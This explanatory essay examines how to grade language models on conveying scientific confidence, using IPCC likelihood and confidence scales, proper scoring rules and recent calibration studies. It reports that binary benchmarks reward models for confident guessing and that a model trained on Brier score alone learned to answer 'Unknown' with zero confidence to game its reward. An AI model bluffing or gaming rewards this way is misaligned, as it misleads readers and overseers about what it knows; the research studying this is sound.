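# Grading AI models on how well they convey expert confidence in scientific claims

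## The confidence scales that scientific assessments use

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Its authors review the published literature and give most of their main findings an expert label, a short phrase such as "very likely" or "medium confidence" that shows how firmly the evidence supports the finding. Many people now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots, about the climate. The models' answers also convey some degree of certainty, through a percentage, a word like "probably" or the absence of any hedge. A true/false test can't detect when a model gets a finding right but conveys far more or far less certainty than the evidence supports.

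Three findings in the *Summary for Policymakers* from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, show how much the labels vary. The *Summary for Policymakers*, which the IPCC's member governments approved in August 2021, states that it is *virtually certain* that hot extremes such as heatwaves have become more frequent and more intense over most land since the 1950s. It gives *medium confidence* to the finding that global surface temperature last stayed 2.5°C or more above its 1850–1900 level over 3 million years ago. It puts the *very likely* range of equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, between 2°C (*high confidence*) and 5°C (*medium confidence*). The IPCC uses these three findings as examples in the diagram that explains its rating method.

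Suppose someone asks when the Earth was last 2.5°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. One model says only that this was more than 3 million years ago. Another gives the same date and adds that the evidence is of moderate strength and that new work could shift it. Under binary grading, which marks an answer only as correct or incorrect, both models get full marks because both have the date right. But the first answer sounds as certain as a flat statement that heatwaves have become more common, so a reader can't tell that experts are more confident about the heatwaves. A model can also understate confidence. If it replies that "some studies suggest heatwaves may have become more common", it is marked correct because it has said nothing false, even though its answer implies doubt that the IPCC's authors do not have.

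Credence is the probability that a person or model actually gives to a claim. Expressed confidence is the degree of certainty that an answer states or implies, in numbers or in words. The two can differ, as when a forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance announces that it will rain. An answer overclaims when it conveys more certainty than the grader's reference, and underclaims when it conveys less. Much of the dispute about grading is over which reference to use. The expert label is an obvious candidate, so it helps to know how the experts arrive at it.

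### From evidence to a confidence level

The IPCC was slow to adopt a common wording for uncertainty. O'Reilly (2022) recounts in *Uncertainty* that only the physical-science working group used formal uncertainty language in the first assessment report. The third report brought the first attempt at a shared standard, but each of the three working groups could still choose its own approach for the fourth. After an outside review, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, recommended one standard for all. The resulting rules are in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, and IPCC authors used them for both the Fifth and Sixth Assessment Reports. The Sixth is still the latest complete assessment. The IPCC (2026) opened the first draft of the Seventh's physical-science volume to expert review only in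 August.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and then grow overconfident in it, so they suggest that each author write down an individual judgement of the uncertainty before the discussion begins. The team then rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good work support the same conclusion. The team must also write its reasons into the chapter, in what the IPCC calls a traceable account, so that a reader can follow a label in the summary back to the studies behind it.

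The two ratings form a grid of nine cells, and confidence is highest in the corner where robust evidence meets high agreement. Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. There is no formula for converting a cell into a level. Under the guidance, confidence should only tend to rise with evidence and agreement, so two teams that both face medium evidence and medium agreement may choose different levels.

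Some findings are reported without a confidence level. When evidence is robust and agreement is high, authors give a confidence level or a probability. When only one of those holds, they do the same if they can, and otherwise report just the ratings for evidence and agreement. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the ratings. These rules don't cover three of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement. One of the three is limited evidence with medium agreement, which is how Allan and colleagues rate a finding in the summary about human influence on ice loss from the Antarctic Ice Sheet. They give no confidence level for it, so a grader who uses only confidence levels can't check an answer about it, even though the experts did state how strong the case is.

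Assessments rarely use the lowest confidence levels. Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve "low" and "very low" for areas of major concern and ask authors to explain why they present such a finding. One example in the summary is the low confidence in any long-term trend in how often tropical cyclones of all strengths occur. For *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences with confidence levels from the three volumes of the Sixth Assessment Report to test language models on them. They left out "very low" because the reports contain almost no such statements, so in practice a grader has four levels to work with.

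### Likelihood terms and plain facts

A likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities. Authors can use one when statistical analysis, model results or a formal survey of expert views gives them grounds to estimate a probability.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
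| More likely than not (optional) | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges are nested, and Mastrandrea and colleagues describe their edges as "fuzzy". An outcome with a probability of 97% is extremely likely, very likely, likely and more likely than not. The guidance tells authors to choose the most informative wording, so "likely" on its own suggests that they did not feel able to say "very likely". But the formal range for "likely" extends to 100%, so a model that gives 95% to a "likely" finding is within that range and probably above what the authors meant. A grader has to decide whether to use the formal range or the meaning the authors probably intended.

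A statement about one end of a range can take a stronger likelihood term than a statement about the whole range. In the Sixth Assessment Report, a "very likely range" is a 90% interval, with 5% of the probability below it and 5% above. The caption to the IPCC's *Figure 7.18* explains that one side of a very likely range therefore corresponds to an "extremely likely" limit. If sensitivity is very likely between 2°C and 5°C, it is extremely likely above 2°C. A model that says "extremely likely" about the lower end has not overclaimed, even though the finding does not use those words.

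The scale authors use for a finding depends on how much they know about the quantity. If they understand the processes poorly or cannot measure them, they report only evidence and agreement. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, or know its size only to an order of magnitude, they assign a confidence level when possible. If they can give a range, they assign it a probability when possible and a confidence level otherwise. If they can work out a probability for an event, they use a likelihood term, and if they have a whole probability distribution, they show it. For these last two kinds of finding, authors should already have high or very high confidence, and they need not state it. The IPCC kept that convention in the Sixth Assessment Report, where a likelihood term without a stated confidence level implies high or very high confidence.

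"Virtually certain" in the heatwave finding thus means that the probability is at least 99% and that there are strong grounds for saying so. The finding about 3 million years ago has a confidence level but no probability. Climate sensitivity needs both scales because a likelihood term usually implies high confidence, and that doesn't hold at the upper end of the range. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), the chapter behind the finding, explains why. All the lines of evidence help to rule out a sensitivity below 1.5°C, but scientists cannot yet rule out one above 5°C. Measured warming constrains the low end well but cannot cap the high end by itself, because feedbacks, particularly from clouds, may amplify warming more in future than they have so far. The chapter therefore gives the 5°C bound medium confidence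 and the other bounds high confidence. A model that answers "very likely between 2°C and 5°C" gives the right range but omits the lower confidence in its upper end, which anyone planning for bad outcomes would want to know.

When evidence and understanding are overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact, without a label from either scale. Allan and colleagues do this when they call it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Government delegates approve the summary sentence by sentence, so the line between a graded finding and a statement of fact is partly negotiated. O'Reilly draws on the published record of the 2021 meeting, where Saudi Arabia objected to "unequivocally" and the co-chair Valérie Masson-Delmotte replied that the sentence was a statement of fact. The delegates compromised by replacing "climate system" with the atmosphere, ocean and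 land. Germany, by contrast, asked why the authors called it only virtually certain that land will continue to warm more than the ocean surface. The authors answered that natural variability can temporarily mask warming in the near term.

A sentence without a confidence label may therefore be one of the most certain in the document. A grader who treats the missing label as missing data, or as a sign of moderate confidence, will penalise models for stating a finding as fact, as the experts did.

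### Confidence is not a probability

A confidence level rates the grounds for a statement, while a likelihood term gives the chance that something is so. Mastrandrea and colleagues write that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", so the five levels, from very low to very high, are not steps from 0 to 100%. Someone who has tossed a fair coin many times, for example, can have very high confidence that the chance of heads is one half. From the same body of research, an IPCC author team might make a "very likely" statement with high confidence or a weaker "likely" statement with very high confidence, and it then has to judge which gives the reader the more balanced picture.

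The probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 100%, so if a claim is very unlikely, its denial is very likely. Confidence levels do not work this way. The IPCC cautions that low confidence in a finding does not necessarily mean high confidence in its opposite. Nor does it mean that the authors distrust the finding, which may be the best conclusion that present knowledge allows. If a model turns low confidence in long-term cyclone trends into "tropical cyclones have probably not become more frequent", its output contains a new finding that the low confidence rating does not support. Similarly, medium confidence in the date of 3 million years does not correspond to 50%, 60% or any other percentage. Anyone who scores a model's percentage against a confidence level has to supply a conversion, because the guidance offers none.

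In the likelihood table, "about as likely as not" means a probability between 33 and 66%. Authors must not use it to express a lack of knowledge, which they convey with the ratings of evidence and agreement. In everyday speech, "fifty-fifty" can mean either a well-studied even chance or that the speaker doesn't know. A model's answer of "50%" may likewise reflect good evidence that the outcome could go either way, or no evidence at all. Experts would label these two cases differently, but a grader who asks models only for a percentage can't tell them apart.

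Mastrandrea and colleagues also want authors to rate a finding separately from any finding it depends on. In the sentence about hot extremes, the effect and its cause similarly have separate ratings. The change is rated virtually certain, while there is high confidence that human-caused climate change is the main driver, meaning that it accounts for more than half of the change. A model can match the experts' confidence in the trend and overstate their confidence in the cause in the same sentence, so a grader has to split an answer into single claims before comparing any of them with a label.

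Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both* that critics have found assessment authors applied the rules for these scales inconsistently. Lay readers also tend to take the likelihood terms as less extreme than the authors intend.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The IPCC calls its labels "calibrated language", meaning a fixed set of terms with agreed definitions, so that an oceanographer and an economist who both write "likely" mean the same range of probabilities. Kause (2022) explains that the IPCC and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, created such language for experts from different disciplines to share. Canada's national climate assessment adopted the IPCC's terms for both confidence and likelihood, which it sets out in the figure *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*.

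To statisticians, calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the claims given those probabilities turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of a thousand events, about seven hundred of them should happen. Following a style guide cannot make a forecaster calibrated in this sense, because calibration is a property of their track record.

Suppose a panel labels 200 findings "very likely", meaning a probability of at least 90%, and later research settles all of them. At least 180 should hold up. If only 150 do, the panel's language was still calibrated in the IPCC's sense, because it used a standard term with a standard definition. But its probabilities were not calibrated in the statistician's sense, because claims that hold up three times in four should have been labeled "likely". The statistical test can't be applied to confidence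 levels, since no frequency corresponds to "medium confidence". One could at most check whether high-confidence findings survive later research more often than medium-confidence ones.

For language models, the ambiguity reflects a real difference in ability. A model trained on the IPCC's reports can learn to write "medium confidence" in the right style, and even beside the right sentences, without being good at judging how often its own claims are true. Another model's stated percentages may closely match how often it is right, even though it has not learned the IPCC's vocabulary. "Calibration" properly refers only to this match between stated percentages and outcomes.

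### Four things to compare an answer with

The model's unqualified answer that the Earth was last 2.5°C warmer more than 3 million years ago can be graded in four ways. A grader who compares its expressed confidence with the truth will find no fault if the date is right, since full certainty in a true claim leaves no gap to penalise. A grader who compares it with the expert assessment will find that it overclaims, because the IPCC had only medium confidence in the date. A third grader might compare it with the model's own credence. If the model gives the date a probability of 98%, the answer is close to faithful expression, which means expressed confidence that matches the model's credence, whether or not that credence is well founded. If the model gives it 60%, the answer misrepresents that credence. Finally, a grader can examine what readers believe after reading the answer. That depends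 on perceived confidence, the degree of certainty that a reader takes from the words. One reader may take the answer as settled science, while another may attribute its certainty to the way chatbots talk.

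## Grading against whether the claim is true

Truth is the only one of these four references that no committee sets. Two author teams with the same evidence may choose different confidence levels, and government delegates can soften a sentence, but none of them can change whether heatwaves have become more common. A grader who uses truth also avoids copying the experts' errors. If the IPCC's authors are too cautious about some class of findings, a model that correctly gives those findings higher probabilities will score better than one that repeats the official labels. The grader also doesn't need a label for the right degree of confidence, because some scoring rules reward it automatically once the outcomes are known.

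Such a grader can't penalize a single flat assertion that happens to be true, such as the answer about 3 million years ago. But a model that asserts everything flatly will get some claims wrong, and under a suitable scoring rule it loses more points on those than it gains on the rest.

### Scores that reward an honest probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their actual credence. The most common proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a claim a 70% probability scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false.

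To see why honesty pays, suppose a model's credence in a claim is p and it reports q. With probability p the claim is true and the loss is (1 − q)². Otherwise the loss is q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term before it is a square, so it is smallest when q equals p. Any exaggeration or understatement adds the square of its size to the expected loss.

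The squaring is essential because grading on the plain gap between report and outcome would reward models for stating every likely claim as a certainty. If a model has a credence of 70% and reports q, its expected loss would be 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling until q reaches 100%.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so a claim given 70% scores 0.36 if true and 1.20 if false. It differs most from the Brier score when the model gives probabilities near 0% or 100%. The Brier loss can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic loss has no upper limit and is infinite if the model gives 100% to a false claim. For ordered categories, such as a scale from low to high, the ranked probability score serves a similar purpose.

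The table shows what a model with a credence of 70% can expect from four different reports.

| Reported probability | Expected mark, binary grading (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | infinite |

Proper scores reward knowledge as well as honesty. The term p(1 − p) is 0.21 for a credence of 70% but only 0.09 for a credence of 90%, so a forecaster whose evidence justifies credences closer to 0 or 100% will do better than an equally honest one who knows less. Measures of calibration alone don't capture this difference. The usual one, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. If 80% of the claims in a test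 are true, a model that gives 80% to every claim has a calibration error of zero, yet its answers don't distinguish the strongest finding from the weakest. For this reason *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which compares ways of training models with a calibrated judge, reports calibration error but uses the Brier and logarithmic scores to choose between methods.

### How binary grading rewards bluffing

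Under binary grading, a model with 70% credence in a claim has an expected score of 0.7 points if it asserts the claim flatly. If it adds "probably", its expected score is the same when the grader ignores the hedge, and lower when the grader treats the hedge as a failure to answer. "I don't know" scores zero, so even a guess with 5% credence has an expected score 0.05 points higher.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confident falsehoods first to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different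 wrong dates.

Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to, because developers tune models to do well on tests that penalise abstention. They prove that under binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever a test-taker believes about the answer. A model that always guesses will score higher on a binary test than one that has the same knowledge but signals its uncertainty correctly. A few specialised tests of honesty can't offset this while the main leaderboards reward guessing, so they want to change the scoring of the main tests.

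Their remedy, borrowed from exams such as the old American SAT, is to deduct points for errors. Each question would come with a stated confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with credence p then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) for answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Our model with a credence of 70% has an expected score of 0.4 for answering at the 50% threshold and −0.2 at the 75% threshold, so it should answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

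Announcing the threshold matters because a sensible penalty for wrong answers depends on how the model will be used. A doctor and a pub-quiz team, for example, want different trade-offs between declining to answer and answering wrongly. If the penalty isn't stated, a model can lose marks just because its answers suit a different penalty.

A single threshold is still too coarse to capture the degrees of confidence that scientific assessments express. At a threshold of 75%, a model should give the same unhedged answer whether its credence is 76% or 99%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete. A grader can recover more detail by repeating a question at several thresholds and noting where the model stops answering.

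Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a fabrication. The group restated its case against accuracy-only testing in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026.

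Some newer factuality tests count errors separately. On one of them, AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to the website Live in the Future. These add up to more than 100%, so the hallucination rate must be a share of some smaller group than all the questions, and the two figures can't be compared directly. Still, a model with respectable accuracy can have a high error rate by another measure, which an accuracy leaderboard would leave out.

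### What tests against outcomes find

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study that gave six sets of questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for numerical confidence. On average, the models gave their favoured answer 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

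That average doesn't show how much difficulty matters. On multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's o3 was right 98% of the time with an average confidence of 83%. On logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

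The question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test that varies difficulty alone. The model is given an American's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The grader compares the stated probability with the actual probability from official life tables. On average, models stated a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the actual chance was 9.6%, and an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, when the actual chance was 92.0%. Models that reason at length before answering had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others.

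The overall excess of nine percentage points therefore depends partly on the questions chosen. An easier mix would have shrunk it and might have reversed it. Outcome scores also require a number, which the hedges readers see most often don't include. The study left out 54 responses in which a model hedged with a phrase such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because the researchers had set no rule for scoring them.

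A test of scientific judgement appears to support the opposite conclusion. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models a biological hypothesis and up to sixteen related experimental results, then asked for the probability that a held-out result supported the hypothesis. The hypotheses came from three domains. In one, a typical hypothesis was that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The other two covered genes that cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and human traits. In each domain, exactly or almost exactly half of the 2,000 test hypotheses were supported. Answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25.

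GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.288 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277, so both did worse than the constant forecast. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 still gave the supported one the higher probability about three times in four. The models scored poorly because their probabilities were too low on average, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence.

Igoe and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to one fixed statement, that the evidence supports the hypothesis. Michael and colleagues measured the model's confidence in whichever answer it favoured. The same answers can therefore be underconfident by Igoe's measure and overconfident by Michael's. Suppose a model gives each of ten hypotheses a 30% chance of being supported, and five are supported. The model is underconfident by Igoe's measure, because it gave 30% and the rate was 50%. But it also favoured "unsupported"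 every time with 70% confidence and was right half the time, which makes it overconfident by 20 points on Michael's measure.

Base rates probably explain part of the low numbers. Only about 9% of measurements in the full drug data show a significant effect, as do about 10% of pairs in the gene dependence data. The researchers raised both shares to 50% for the test. A model whose probabilities reflect how rare real effects are will look too doubtful on such a set, though the same probabilities might be useful to a working biologist. The results by domain fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202, well below 0.25, on the genetic variant data, which come from a catalogue of published associations where positive findings are plentiful.

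Telling the models to start from an even chance improved their calibration modestly but made them worse at ranking hypotheses. Refitting their probabilities using known answers worked better. It lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 0.277 to 0.200 without changing what the model knew, so most of its deficit came from how it scaled its probabilities. A grader needs settled cases from the same field to make this correction.

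### Training on calibration

Developers can use proper scores to train models as well as to grade them. Much current training of reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, which creates the same incentives as a binary test. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is the usual 1 or 0 minus the Brier score. A correct answer therefore receives 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one receives −q².

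A model cannot gain by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and attaching zero confidence to it. If an answer has a chance p of being correct and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The expected reward is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, 0.16 for one with a 40% chance, and zero for a deliberate error.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with questions that require combining facts from several passages. Calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the model's calibration error was 0.40 before training. Ordinary training raised it to 0.46, and RLCR lowered it to 0.21, which is still large.

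The correctness point is necessary. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the Brier score or logarithmic score alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. The model had learned to give replies such as "Unknown" with zero confidence, which count as wrong and are therefore perfectly calibrated. When they kept the correctness point but doubled the weight of the Brier term, accuracy fell proportionally more on difficult questions. In one set, it dropped from 21% to 10% on the hardest group and from 63% to 53% on the easiest.

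The loophole exists because the model chooses which claim to make. If the grader supplies the claim and asks only for its probability, the model gains nothing from a deliberate error, and the Brier score works on its own. Igoe and colleagues trained an open model this way on their biological hypotheses. Its three versions reached Brier scores between 0.177 and 0.207, better than both frontier models as tested. Part of that gain comes from learning that half the hypotheses in the set have support, which wouldn't help outside that set. But after the researchers refitted every model's probabilities, their best version still scored better than Claude Opus 5 (0.171 versus 0.200).

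Tan and colleagues also connect this kind of training to the announced thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. Suppose a model is quizzed at every threshold and answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds the threshold. They prove that a weighted average of its marks over all the thresholds is a proper score, provided every threshold has some weight. With weights of 2(1 − t), which favour low thresholds, a correct answer at confidence q averages 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one averages −q², exactly as in the RLCR reward. The two remedies for binary grading are therefore closely related. RLCR has the model state a probability, which under announced thresholds can be inferred from when the model declines to answer.

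Later work addresses weaknesses in the confidence number a model states. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) shows that a model can give different confidences for responses with the same answer, so its method trains on the spread of answers across repeated attempts instead. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the stated number but adds a confidence that the model expresses about its reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets targets by combining whether each answer is correct with the model's success rate on that question. Because the model always succeeds or always fails on many questions, 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. Training on them directly would concentrate the model's confidence at those two values, so the method rebalances the data first.

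### Claims with no outcome yet

The main objection to grading against truth is that many assessed claims have no outcome to check. For example, nobody can look up whether climate sensitivity is below 5°C, because carbon dioxide hasn't yet doubled and the climate would take centuries to settle if it did. Research on calibration mostly uses mathematics and trivia, partly because their answers are easy to check.

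Even when a claim's outcome is known, it is weak evidence about whether a single probability was well judged. If a model gives a claim a 70% probability and the claim proves false, the model's Brier score is 0.49, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get the same score on three in ten of the claims it gave 70%.

People who favor grading against truth reply that the grader should score many claims together. This can work, but small differences between models take many claims to detect. Suppose that 70% of the claims in a test are true, and that one model gives each claim 70% while another gives each 100%. The second model's Brier score will be worse by 0.09 on average. With about 37 independent claims, that gap equals two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Distinguishing a model that always says 70% from one that always says 80% takes about 340 claims. A real test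 would need more, because climate findings are seldom independent. An error about the pace of warming, for example, would affect claims about heatwaves, ice and sea level together.

Graders can use claims from questions that were open when scientists first assessed them but have since been settled by later evidence. However, a model may remember that evidence from its training text. Michael and colleagues found strong signs that the model was drawing on official life tables in 22% of responses to their lifespan questions, and in more than 70% of DeepSeek-R1's responses. The hard-easy effect remained when they removed every suspect response. Graders could instead use results published after a model's training data ends, but this leaves far fewer claims.

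Settled claims may also differ from unsettled ones, because evidence tends to resolve narrow, measurable questions first, while questions like climate sensitivity stay open for decades. Somebody also has to declare a claim settled. A measurement and a fixed statistical criterion can settle the result of a drug experiment, but the declaration for a broad climate finding may come from the next expert assessment, in which case the grade again depends on a committee's judgment.

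For climate sensitivity, then, a grader has to infer a model's reliability from its record on other claims. Igoe and colleagues measured how well such a record carries over by training on two of their biological domains and testing on the third. Between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration carried over, though the identical 50:50 balance in all three domains may have helped. Almost none of the improvement in telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones carried over. A good record on settled questions is therefore some reason to trust a model's overall level of confidence in a new field, but much less reason to trust its judgement about which claims in that field are true.

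## Grading against the expert assessment

A model's record on settled questions is only indirect evidence about an open question, which an expert assessment addresses directly. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, count more than 800 lead authors and review editors for the IPCC's fifth report, and even more subsidiary authors and reviewers. Someone writing test questions for language models can't repeat that work. When nobody can look up the outcome, a reviewed assessment is the best available summary of what the evidence supports.

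An answer that conveys more or less certainty than the experts have misinforms its reader even when the claim is true. Suppose a model tells the planners of a sea wall, without qualification, that a doubling of carbon dioxide will warm the planet by less than 5°C, and this turns out to be correct. The evidence did not rule out greater warming, but the answer gave the planners no reason to consider it, so they may have skipped a cheap safeguard against it. Bradley and colleagues quote the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 that what people do about an opinion depends as much on their confidence in it as on the opinion itself.

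The same argument arises in football forecasting. One forecast gives a home win 100%, another gives it 90% and a draw 10%, and the home team wins. An earlier paper had ranked the first forecast higher, since no forecast can do better than giving the actual result 100%. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that if the true chances were 90% and 10%, the second forecast was better. Over many such matches there would eventually be a draw, to which the first forecast gave no chance. Wheatcroft would judge forecasts against the true chances, but concedes that nobody knows these for a real match. They are also unknown for a scientific claim, but an expert label is at least a careful estimate of them.

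### What a wrong probability costs

Grading against experts is closely related to grading against outcomes. Suppose the experts give a claim a probability of q and the model's answer gives it p. If the experts have the odds right, the expected Brier loss takes the same form as in the argument for honest reporting, with the experts' probability in place of the model's credence:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

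The term q(1 − q) reflects the uncertainty that the experts report, and no answer can reduce it. The term (p − q)² is the avoidable part. A grader who has the experts' probability can penalize the model for that part alone, without waiting for the outcome.

Take a finding that the IPCC rates "likely", and let q be 0.78, which is halfway between 66% and 90%.

| Model's probability | Avoidable Brier loss | Total expected Brier loss | Avoidable logarithmic loss |
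|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0529 | 0.2245 | 0.12 |
| 78% | 0 | 0.1716 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.0441 | 0.2157 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.0484 | 0.2200 | infinite |

The Brier score rates an estimate of 99% slightly better than one of 55%, because 99% is 21 points from the experts' 78% and 55% is 23 points away. The logarithmic score reverses the order and penalizes 99% about four times as heavily as 55%, because an estimate of 99% leaves only a 1% chance of error where the experts allow 22%.

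The comparison also depends on the number chosen for "likely". A grader who converts labels to single numbers makes this choice, perhaps without noticing. The midpoint of the range from 66% to 100% is 83%. With q at 0.83, the avoidable Brier loss is 0.0256 for an answer of 99% and 0.0784 for one of 55%, so understating the finding now adds about three times as much loss as overstating it.

Using q in place of outcomes removes luck from the grade. With outcomes, it took about 340 independent claims to distinguish a model that always says 70% from one that always says 80%. If the grader knows that q is 70%, one claim is enough, because the second model loses 0.01 on every claim and the first loses nothing. But any error in q also makes the grade wrong. If findings with a q of 78% hold up 90% of the time, a model that correctly gives them 90% loses 0.0144 on each one. Adding more claims doesn't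 average this error out, because it has the same direction every time. The size of such errors depends on the quality of the labels.

### Likelihood terms as ranges

The IPCC publishes probability ranges, so a grader doesn't have to pick a single number. One simple rule gives no penalty to a probability inside the range and penalizes a probability outside it by the squared distance to the nearest edge. An answer of 55% for a "likely" finding is 11 points below the edge at 66%, so its penalty is 0.0121. The penalty grows slowly at first (an answer of 64% gets only 0.0004), which suits these ranges because the IPCC calls their edges fuzzy.

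This penalty is the smallest avoidable loss that any q within the range would give, so it gives the model the benefit of the doubt. Bradley and colleagues describe a view of probability that supports this leniency, in which someone with limited evidence should hold a whole set of probabilities, all of them permissible. If every probability from 66% upwards is permissible given the experts' evidence, then answers of 70% and 85% are both acceptable. A grader who instead considers every q in the range equally plausible, and averages the loss over them, gets the loss at the midpoint plus a constant. This justifies the single-number method, but only for graders who accept that assumption.

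The result then depends on whether the range for "likely" extends to its formal upper end of 100% (the nested reading) or stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins (the exclusive reading).

| Model's probability for a "likely" finding | Nested reading, 66–100% | Exclusive reading, 66–90% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0121 | 0.0121 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.0081 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.0100 |

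Both the official definition and an older one support the nested reading. In its guidance notes for the Fourth Assessment Report, the IPCC (2005) defined "likely" as a probability above 66%, with no upper limit. But a grading rule based on this reading detects only underclaiming, and detecting overclaiming was half the reason for grading against experts. The ranges for "more likely than not", "likely", "very likely", "extremely likely" and "virtually certain" all end at 100%, so a model that asserts every such finding with total certainty loses no points.

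The exclusive reading rests on the instruction to authors to choose the most informative wording. The way authors weaken results also supports it. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, describes three studies behind the Sixth Assessment Report's estimate of how much humans warmed the planet by 2010–2019. Their 90% intervals were 0.89–1.17°C, 0.92–1.30°C and 0.94–1.22°C. The IPCC's authors chose a range wide enough to cover all three, 0.8–1.3°C, and called it only "likely". For a similar estimate in the fifth report, the authors explained that they had moved down from "very likely" to allow for remaining sources of uncertainty. A model that assigns the range a 95% probability therefore matches the studies' statistics without accounting for the experts' reason for discounting them.

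Still, authors may avoid "very likely" because they are unwilling to vouch for a probability of 90% or more, not because they have concluded that it is lower. Dethier leaves open whether high confidence in a "likely" statement means high confidence in "likely" or in "likely but not virtually certain". The exclusive reading also has problems elsewhere on the scale. The InterAcademy Council's review of the IPCC, *Climate change assessments* (2010), points out that a probability of 55% is both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not". Ending each range where the next term begins doesn't separate those two. And "very likely" would end at 95% or 99%, depending on whether the authors were using the optional term "extremely likely".

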